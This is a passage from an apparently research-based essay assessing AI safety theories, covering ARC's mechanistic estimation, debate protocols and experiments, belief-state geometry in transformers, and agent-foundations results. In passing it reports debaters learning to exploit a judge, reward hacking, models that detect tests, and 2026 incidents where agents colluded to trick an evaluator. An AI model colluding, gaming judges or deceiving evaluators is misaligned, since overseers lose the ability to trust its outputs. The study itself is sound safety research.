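The evidence so far is mixed. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), by an entrant called skye_nygaard, describes running every network on the same fixed set of well-spread inputs. This method is not mechanistic, yet it scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on 50 public test networks. Its error was 2.7 times lower, and the rest of the advantage was a bonus for using less computing. But this may be far from the best entry. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites an entrant who found that 864 of 1,405 submissions scored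 better than their own, nearly all without a published description. Entries closed on 17 October, and the organisers were still re-running the Phase 1 entries to decide the Phase 1 results when AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) appeared.

Only the prizes for the best score can fairly test the prediction made by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), because ARC awards the separate prizes for the best algorithmic idea at its own discretion, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods.

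A stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, has already been disproved. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) studied it in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1/N after N samples, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. They conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite, which requires its error to fall slightly faster. They found estimators that do so for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that solve a random logic puzzle. In a collaboration with ARC, an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general claim, and the researchers verified it in the proof-checking language Lean.

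The conjecture mattered because it might have replaced the word "mechanistic" with a property that a computer could check. ARC could then have searched for estimators with that property, without judging whether each one was mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues say the result made them less hopeful about finding a simple formal substitute, but only slightly less confident in the matching sampling principle and ARC's overall agenda. They now regard the person-year they spent on the conjecture as a strategic mistake.

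ARC reasonably kept the matching sampling principle, since the counterexample does not contradict it. But it is hard to see what result would contradict it. If someone found a network for which no known mechanistic estimator matched sampling, ARC could reply that nobody had found the right explanation yet. In Lakatos's terms, the principle is a hard core with a protective belt around it, and the test is whether ARC's adjustments lead to new successes. Adopting the sampling benchmark did, because it led the researchers to the corrections that made cumulant propagation work. The refuted conjecture has not yet produced anything comparable, although ARC still finds the conjectured property useful as a rough target for AI systems that search for estimators.

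### Objections and replies

ARC itself has raised some of the most serious objections, including one about obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code that running it wouldn't reveal. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would add nothing to sampling. ARC replies that its tools would track the structure as it forms during training, before it could be hidden. This may work for a developer who cooperates from the start, but it would not help an inspector who receives only the finished weights.

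Another objection is that the explanation might be false. It could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and ARC does not require the estimator to check it. ARC argues that checking is unnecessary if the algorithm that builds explanations is guaranteed to be accurate on average over the randomness in training. Requiring a check could multiply the computation required by the number of weights, which would be infeasible for a network with trillions of them. However, a guarantee on average is weaker than a guarantee about the particular model a developer wants to release.

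Even if every behaviour has an explanation, finding it might take far more computing than training the network did. Christiano regards the assumption that it won't as ARC's riskiest. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that mathematicians have usually been able to explain by hand what they discovered by hand, so gradient descent might be able to find explanations for what it has discovered. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%. The history is weak evidence, because the phenomena that mathematicians noticed and chose to study may have been unusually easy to explain.

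In reply to a commenter on the essay, Christiano also concedes that developers could push existing safety methods much further than they do, and calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's. A new theory would not prevent an AI takeover caused by developers applying known methods badly.

### When would failure show?

Christiano's summer 2026 essay describes ARC's work as a specific and falsifiable technical bet. If ARC fails, he sees "a significant probability that we'll figure it out within the next 6-12 months", a period that runs from early 2027 to about August 2027. He did not say that ARC would probably fail in that time, or that it would succeed if no failure had appeared by then.

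Suppose an observer starts from Christiano's 10% chance of full success, and thinks that if ARC is failing, it has a 60% chance of recognising this by August 2027. If ARC has recognised no failure by then, the observer's estimate of the chance of full success should rise to about 22%. This holds only if ARC looks hard for signs of failure and reports what it finds. ARC's prompt account of the refuted conjecture is an encouraging sign that it would.

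Christiano defines success more precisely than failure. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, do so for models trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that sampling cannot. Nobody should expect all of this by August 2027, so a useful test needs an earlier milestone. These results by then would be good reasons to conclude that the bet was failing:

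- ARC still does not fully understand one non-trivial example of structure in a simple model, which is Winer's red flag.
- No mechanistic estimator matches sampling at equal cost on a small network with every layer trained.
- On small networks where researchers do find explanations, the cost of finding them grows much faster than the cost of training.
- Someone proves that a natural class of networks has no explanation short enough for the matching sampling principle.

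Losing the contest would be less serious, because a 32-layer network only 256 units wide is an unusually bad case for ARC's current method. It would still be evidence against a prediction ARC made with confidence.

Nobody can yet use ARC's method for a practical job on a real AI system. But the method has already won a fair comparison on a problem that ARC defined in advance, which SLT has not done.

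| Test | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Partly passed | Cumulant propagation gives accurate numbers for random networks, but ARC has only cruder methods for small trained ones |
| Advance prediction | Partly passed | The error fell with width as the theory implied, but a stronger conjecture proved false and the contest has yet to settle another prediction |
| Baseline | Passed for wide, shallow random networks | It beats sampling for the same amount of arithmetic, but often loses in clock time and can lose in deeper networks |
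| Scale | Not passed | The main tests used untrained networks at most 256 units wide |
| Outside use | Not passed | Contest entrants work on ARC's problem for prizes, and none is known to use its method for another job |
| Safety decision | Not passed | No developer is known to have changed how it trains, tests or releases a model because of a mechanistic estimate |

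## Have theories of debate and of belief tracking held up in trained models?

Mechanistic estimation has hardly been applied to trained networks, but two other theories led to experiments on them much sooner. Debate theory describes how a person could supervise an AI system more capable than they are. In experiments, debate has helped some judges and not others, and these experiments barely test the most important part of the theory. Computational mechanics describes what a good predictor has to keep track of. It led to an unusually specific prediction that came true, but nobody has yet found a practical use for the theory.

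### Why a weak judge might be enough

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The proposal works only if honesty is the better strategy. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a reason to think it could be.

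When two debaters dispute the result of a million-step computation that the judge has no time to repeat, the debater who asserts the result has to state what the computer's memory held halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half of the computation contains an error, and the opponent says which half. The debater who asserted the result then states what the memory held at the midpoint of that half, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds, a single step remains, which the judge can check.

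Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round. Irving and his co-authors proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Ordinary arguments might narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a dispute about a large change to a company's software comes down to which version of a library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

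### Flaws that nobody can find

The 2018 proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the error. Human debaters don't have that power, and in experiments they could not always find it. Irving told 80,000 Hours in an interview that Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, asked people to debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes fixed several weaknesses in the rules but could not fix one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument in which neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that an honest opponent ought to be able to point to it.

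Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and prime numbers give an example. Let N be the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime. A dishonest debater can claim that it is, divide the numbers from 2 to √N into ten ranges, and assert for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but finding it would mean factoring N, the problem whose difficulty protects RSA encryption. If the honest debater picks a range at random in each round, and that range is then divided into ten again, it has a one in a million chance of picking the range with the factor six times in a row.

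Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by giving up this narrowing. A debater must write out a complete argument in steps a person could check, and the honest side can then always win with a realistic amount of computing. The theorem therefore assumes a complete argument exists and is short enough to write. For the software change, that would mean documentation that answers every plausible objection in advance.

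### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 protocol, which they developed with Piliouras and others, keeps the narrowing but no longer asks anyone to find the flaw:

1. One system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The other system, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
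4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns more when the estimator's error is larger, but only if the prover correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low. In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten assertions is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. This rejects the conclusion without the estimator knowing where the flaw is. The prover cannot find the flaw either, so it will probably pick a true assertion, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, and so does the reward.

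The theorem shows that an honest prover can secure a minimum reward if it can answer every subquestion that might come up and its argument is stable. It also shows that if the prover is dishonest, some estimator can keep its reward low with limited extra computing, even if the argument is unstable. An unstable argument may therefore cause the protocol to reject a true answer, but it does not help a false answer get accepted.

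An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do, ρ is 4, because many studies would have to be wrong together to overturn the conclusion. In a chain of ten steps that all have to be right, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that training gets a useful signal from roughly one debate in ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is one in 64 for the drug studies and one in 1,000 for the chain. Picking one of ten subclaims at random in each round would also reach a single flaw once in 1,000 debates, so for the chain the protocol improves little on random choice. The researchers suggest leaving mathematical proofs to a proof checker and using debate for conclusions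 that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

Several of the theorem's other conditions would be hard to meet in practice. The limit on the estimator's extra work contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, though the actual extra work may be less. The person who makes the final judgement has to be right, and the protocol has no defence against systematic human error. Honest debate can also do harm. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), honest debaters who follow the rules can still disclose information that their overseers wanted to keep private.

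The first version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then became co-authors. Even after this correction, Irving told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution" to obfuscated arguments.

### Would training reach the equilibrium?

The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on when the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then plays its best reply. If the theorem's conditions hold, the prover answers almost every question correctly in any such equilibrium.

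Training may never reach the equilibrium. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, the equilibrium is to play at random, but two players who keep adjusting to each other's recent moves can cycle forever. The proof also does not provide a way to train the estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that would build it, but each step of that procedure needs the correct answers, which the debate is supposed to find.

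Resolution, where Irving is now chief scientist, says debate is "useless" if practical training cannot reach the safe equilibria. It hopes learning theory, possibly including singular learning theory, will show which equilibria training reaches. A developer could detect some failures, because a prover's average reward falls below a known threshold when training has not worked. But that check also requires a good enough estimator.

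### Does debate help real judges?

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions about stories the judge could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate similar questions. After a debate, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

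These comparisons favour debate in two ways. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real adviser would usually defend the answer it believed. The debaters could also quote a story that the judge had not read. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

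*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic also examined the answer and could agree or disagree with it. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

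| Task | Debater and critic | Judge | Change from consultancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

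Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. Irving says today's models manage only a couple of turns of back-and-forth before their accuracy declines. The experiment is good evidence that a second opinion helps, but it hardly tests the theorem, in which debate's advantage comes from narrowing a dispute over many rounds.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate improved people's accuracy but in most settings brought AI judges no comparable gain. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about obscure scientific and technological developments, chosen so that about half the judges would start with a false belief. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Since the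 two groups started from different levels, the final gap of nine points between them is probably a better guide to the benefit of debate than the 16-point rise. Even after debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time.

Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. Individually, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that what people learned carried over to related questions, but their statistical test does not support this.

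These experiments used models that had already been trained, whereas the original proposal was to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 attempts at such training. Wells and colleagues rewarded debaters according to the verdicts of a weaker model acting as judge, which improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than standard training on an AI system's feedback. This is the most encouraging result for safety so far because it concerns what a model learns to do, but it is still some way from showing that training reaches the equilibrium in the theorem.

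### How an ideal predictor updates its beliefs

Computational mechanics grew out of physicists' work on how well anyone can predict a chaotic system. It starts with a source of data that has hidden states, called a hidden Markov model. At each step the source emits a symbol and may change state. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each state, known as a belief state. If η is the list of probabilities before the observer sees symbol x, the new list is

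η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a source in one state will emit x and move to another.

Suppose a machine is either working or faulty. It emits a beep with probability 0.1 when working and 0.8 when faulty, and is otherwise silent. After each step it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with even odds hears a beep:

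1. The probability that the machine was working and beeped is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability that it was faulty and beeped is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.
2. Dividing each by their total, 0.45, gives an 11% chance that it was working and an 89% chance that it was faulty.
3. The machine may since have switched. The chance that it is working now is 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.1, or about 19%.

The observer now expects another beep with probability 0.67, up from 0.45 at the start. If the machine is silent instead, the same calculation puts the chance that it is working back at about 51%.

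With two states, a belief is a point on a line. With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each symbol moves the point by a fixed rule that squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region. Applying these rules repeatedly can produce a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

A mathematician can draw this fractal from the description of the source alone, before training any network. There was a reason to expect it inside a trained network, because one that predicts as well as possible has to represent two histories differently somewhere if they lead to different beliefs. Such histories may eventually require different predictions, even if they require the same one now. But the theory does not require the network to arrange them in the shape of the triangle. Someone had built a transformer by hand that solved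 a similar task with a different arrangement, so the prediction that the fractal would appear could have failed.

### The fractal and what followed

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this by training a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on a source with three states and three symbols. They then looked for the flat slice of its 64-dimensional internal activity that best matched the ideal beliefs. They found the fractal there, and it appeared gradually during training and vanished when they shuffled which belief went with which history.

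The famous fractal picture is weaker evidence than it looks, because for this source the probabilities of the next symbol contain the same information as the beliefs. A network that stored only those probabilities would produce the same fractal. Another experiment in the same paper rules out this explanation for a different source, in which different beliefs often lead to the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between points in the network's activity matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31).

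Transformers read all the earlier symbols in parallel, whereas the ideal observer updates one symbol at a time. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* examines how transformers handle this difference. Partway through the network, the researchers found a different, unexpected fractal. They explained its shape only afterwards, by assuming that each earlier symbol adds a separate correction to the belief. But the same equations also gave the rate at which older symbols lose influence, and the trained network matched it closely.

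The strongest prediction comes from *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), which combined five independent sources, each with three hidden dimensions, into one stream of symbols. Tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and tracking each source separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's activity, compared with the 135 expected if it had tracked every combination. The result held in a larger network with plenty of room for all 242. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, networks still began with about ten dimensions and added more later.

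*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to agents that respond to each other. A transformer that had learned to predict two such agents kept a separate belief about each. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. The method did not work for every process they tried.

### How far does this reach beyond synthetic data?

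All of these networks learned from artificial sources. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which the UK's Alignment Project helped to fund, instead studied six ordinary language models with up to nine billion weights. The researchers gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters from an artificial source. After several thousand letters, the models predicted the source fairly well, and the researchers could read the ideal beliefs from the models' activity with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they substituted another belief, the predictions shifted accordingly.

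The R² values are high partly because a simple formula can easily fit something in thousands of dimensions. Sequences with only short-range patterns also gave surprisingly good fits, though usually worse ones. The model that Balcells and colleagues studied most closely typically predicted about as accurately as a simple method that looks at only the last three to five letters. The prompts were still artificial, and the researchers chose sources with distinctive belief patterns.

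*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) comes closest to natural text. One language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally changed to a neighbour. A small transformer trained from scratch on this text tracked the hidden direction with an R² of 0.49. A control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random scored 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit came from recognising each direction's effect on the words. Only about 0.08 came from learning how the directions followed one another.

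Jerpelea found clearer evidence in how the model arranged the eight directions. An initial plot showed them in a ring, but this could have come from the model's memory of the previous direction. After removing that effect, Jerpelea compared all 2,520 possible orders and found that the true one fit best. It did not fit best in either control model. The experiment still relied on a hidden variable that Jerpelea had planted.

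### A clear route and a sharp prediction

If debate worked as the theorem describes, developers could use it to train systems they cannot supervise directly. The use of belief geometry is much less obvious. For instance, an overseer would like to know whether a model believes it is being tested. Deriving the ideal belief from the theory would require a mathematical description of how tests and real conversations produce text, which nobody has. The usual alternative is to label some examples and train a probe, which requires no computational mechanics. The theory might still help researchers work out how many dimensions a belief should occupy, or design tools that find separate beliefs without labels.

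| Test | Debate | Belief geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Partly passed: researchers measure judges' accuracy, but these experiments did not measure stability | Passed where researchers know the hidden process |
| Advance prediction | Partly passed: debate helped some judges, but people exposed a flaw the original theory had missed | Passed: the fractal and the number of dimensions both matched |
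| Baseline | Partly passed: debate often beat a single adviser, but one critique did as well as a longer debate | Not passed: nobody has shown that it does a practical job better than a probe |
| Scale | Partly passed: the debaters were capable recent models, but the debates were short | Partly passed: it appeared in models with up to nine billion weights, on artificial sequences |
| Outside use | Not passed: other groups test debate, but none is known to rely on it | Not passed: researchers study it, but none is known to use it for another job |
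| Safety decision | Not passed: no developer is known to have changed a decision about a risky model because of it | Not passed, for the same reason |

A direct test of prover-estimator debate would train a prover and an estimator on problems where the experimenters know the answer but neither system can find the flaw in a false argument. If the estimator learned to express the right amount of doubt and the prover stopped winning with false arguments, training would have come close to the behaviour the theorem describes. A comparable test of belief geometry would check whether it can reveal a belief, in a model trained on ordinary text, that a probe with the same data and computing budget misses.

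## What has the mathematics of idealised agents produced?

Agent foundations has led to far fewer experiments than debate theory or computational mechanics. Its researchers study reasoners that nobody can build yet, such as one with unlimited time to think. They hope that some facts about agents hold whatever the agents are made of, and that knowing these facts would help people design safer AI.

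Results about idealised agents are hard to score because nobody can directly compare an ideal reasoner with a trained network and measure the error. Much of the work is also a search for the right definition. That search succeeds when it lets people ask a question precisely for the first time, and the people best placed to judge whether it has are usually those who wrote the definition.

### A market in unproved statements

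Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the world but not about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the definition of π, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be as certain of it as that 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who had not done the calculation would sensibly give it a probability of 10%.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day a slow theorem prover proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

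Such a reasoner has to learn any pattern a trader could exploit. Suppose it kept charging 5 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7" as n grew. If there is no quick way to predict the digits, about one share in ten pays out, so a trader who bought them all would make 5 cents a share on average. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing how to build one:

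1. List every fast trading strategy, and cap how much each can lose.
2. Combine the strategies into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list.
3. On day n, search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, whichever statements turn out to be true.
4. Publish those prices and repeat the next day.

The combined trader can gain at most $1 in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). If any single strategy could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too, so no single strategy can.

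*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version by the same researchers, lists twelve properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. The researchers designed logical inductors to have only two, being computable and being hard to exploit. The other ten followed, including well-calibrated probabilities and an expectation that one's later beliefs will be more accurate. Because one simple condition implies so many of these properties, it is probably a natural definition.

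Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". One of its steps is a brute-force search, and most of its guarantees hold only in the limit. They also proved that no computer could work out in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of each provable statement. The algorithm doesn't make decisions, although Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the idea to decisions in 2023. Theorists have built on logical induction, but nobody appears to use it to reason about a real AI system.

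### Programs that prove each other trustworthy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so one extra space in either program's code makes both defect.

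In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) proposed FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

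1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate too. Anyone can verify this from the code, so the formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

FairBot never cooperates with a defector, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages.

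This version might search for a proof forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) showed that two FairBots that give up after checking all proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists how high the limit must be as an open problem, and the answer will determine whether the argument could ever apply to programs that have to act quickly.

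Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, wrote this theory in Lean and settled what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which Critch and two co-authors had left open. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues chose, the same swap turns any proof into another of equal length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates and loses.

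Their work on partial information matters more for safety, because real AI systems can rarely read each other's code. They proved that if each player can always change its action without changing what its opponent sees, transparency makes no difference to the stable outcomes, so both players still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They point out that tests of an AI system have the same weakness if the system can tell when it is being tested.

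In one set of simulations, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more. That would be a problem for debate, where cooperating would mean colluding against the judge. An experimenter could test whether real models behave the same way by varying what debaters know about each other.

### When must two minds share a concept?

A person and an AI system might make the same predictions while thinking in completely different concepts. If so, people might be unable to specify what they want in terms that the system uses. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when this cannot happen. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

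- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. It can be measured from any sizeable part of the gas, and someone who knows it can learn almost nothing more about one part from the motion of molecules in a distant part.

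Suppose Alice uses a natural latent. Bob gives the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ as she does, but explains the connection between them with his own latent. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Each observation alone reveals Alice's latent, so the two observations share that information, and Bob's latent has to contain everything they share. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee whatever latent Bob chooses, because he could choose X₁ or X₂ itself.

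If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, its conclusion still holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

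The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions seriously limits the theorem. An AI system far more capable than people would predict many things better than they do, and the theorem covers only those parts of the world where their predictions agree. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Even when one exists, the translation might be too complicated for anyone to compute, and the theorem doesn't show where in a network to look for the latent.

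Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn words from a few examples and that different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. But people knew both facts before the theorem, and shared experience or shared training data could also explain them. The paper contains no experiment on a trained network.

### Learning when every hypothesis is incomplete

A Bayesian learner's usual guarantees assume that one of its hypotheses is true, but the world is more complicated than anything a learner can represent. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with this. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For a hypothesis H, the learner picks the action a with the best worst case:

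maximise over a: the minimum, over all P in H, of the expected reward from a under P

Suppose a learner's hypothesis is that machine A pays out between 40% and 70% of the time, and machine B between 50% and 55%. The learner chooses B, which guarantees a payout rate of at least 50%. The hypothesis can be true even if it doesn't specify what makes the rates vary within those ranges.

The learner still has to find out which of its hypotheses are true. Theorists measure its regret, which here means how far its reward falls short of what a true hypothesis guarantees. In 2024 Kosoy proved bounds on regret for a learner that repeatedly chooses between options like these machines. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much broader class of problems, including a form of reinforcement learning, and improved on the best earlier bounds for two special cases. They did not try to make the calculations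 fast.

These results are easier to evaluate than most work in agent foundations, because other learning theorists prove bounds of the same kind. However, the theory helps only if the learner has hypotheses that are both true and informative. The hypothesis "anything might happen", for example, is always true but yields no guarantee. Nobody appears to have shown that the theory improves the behaviour of a large trained model.

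### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's retreat

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was the main home of agent foundations. It published a technical agenda for the field in 2014, and it employed all five researchers behind *Logical Induction*. Its strategy statements then record a steady loss of hope:

- In November 2018 it announced new research directions that involved more engineering, and said it would keep most of the results private. Agent foundations continued alongside them.
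- In December 2020 it reported that these newer directions had largely failed.
- In January 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to stop the development of the most powerful systems.

By the middle of 2024 its agent foundations team had left.

The main reason MIRI gave in 2024 for retreating from this work was lack of time. It never said that its theorems were about the wrong things, and the work it declared a failure in 2020 was the newer programme. The retreat is therefore strong evidence that people who knew the work well did not expect it to help AI safety soon, but much weaker evidence that it never will. Supporters can reply that the deadline is uncertain, that theory needs little funding, and that methods good enough for the first very capable systems may fail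 on later ones. But after ten years the programme still had not produced a quantity that anyone could measure in a trained model, so MIRI's leaders had little evidence that more time would help.

### "Not really math, not really science"

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, explains why outsiders find the field confusing. Altair wants to understand agents, which are real, but works almost entirely by reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems. Experiments on powerful agents are impossible because such agents do not exist, and building one to study would be far too dangerous. Altair also thinks that existing models don't show the phenomenon being studied, and that researchers already have enough information about agents but do not yet understand it.

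An anonymous critic replied that people and current AI models are both at least partly agents and can be studied now. If a theory explains nothing about either, the critic argued, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI system. The critic added that someone who cannot think of a relevant experiment cannot find out that a theory is wrong.

Another reader, aysja, answered with a list of ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity, and pointed out that most experiments lead nowhere either. The critic responded that scientists kept those ideas because they later passed tests, and that an experiment that rules out an idea is useful. A third reader compared the field to string theory. Altair clarified that the work constantly involves checking assumptions against reality, and that tests will come once there is a theory with strong claims.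 Altair did not yet have such a theory after a little over three years.

Altair's argument that there is nothing to study has weakened since August 2025. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Agent foundations should be able to help explain why agents with no obvious reason to cooperate did so, and there are now records to compare its explanations with.

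### What does the Turing comparison show?

Altair's best historical example is Alan Turing, who worked out a theory of computation before anyone had built a modern computer. According to Altair, Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Readers of *Agent foundations* doubted this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair admitted not being very confident.

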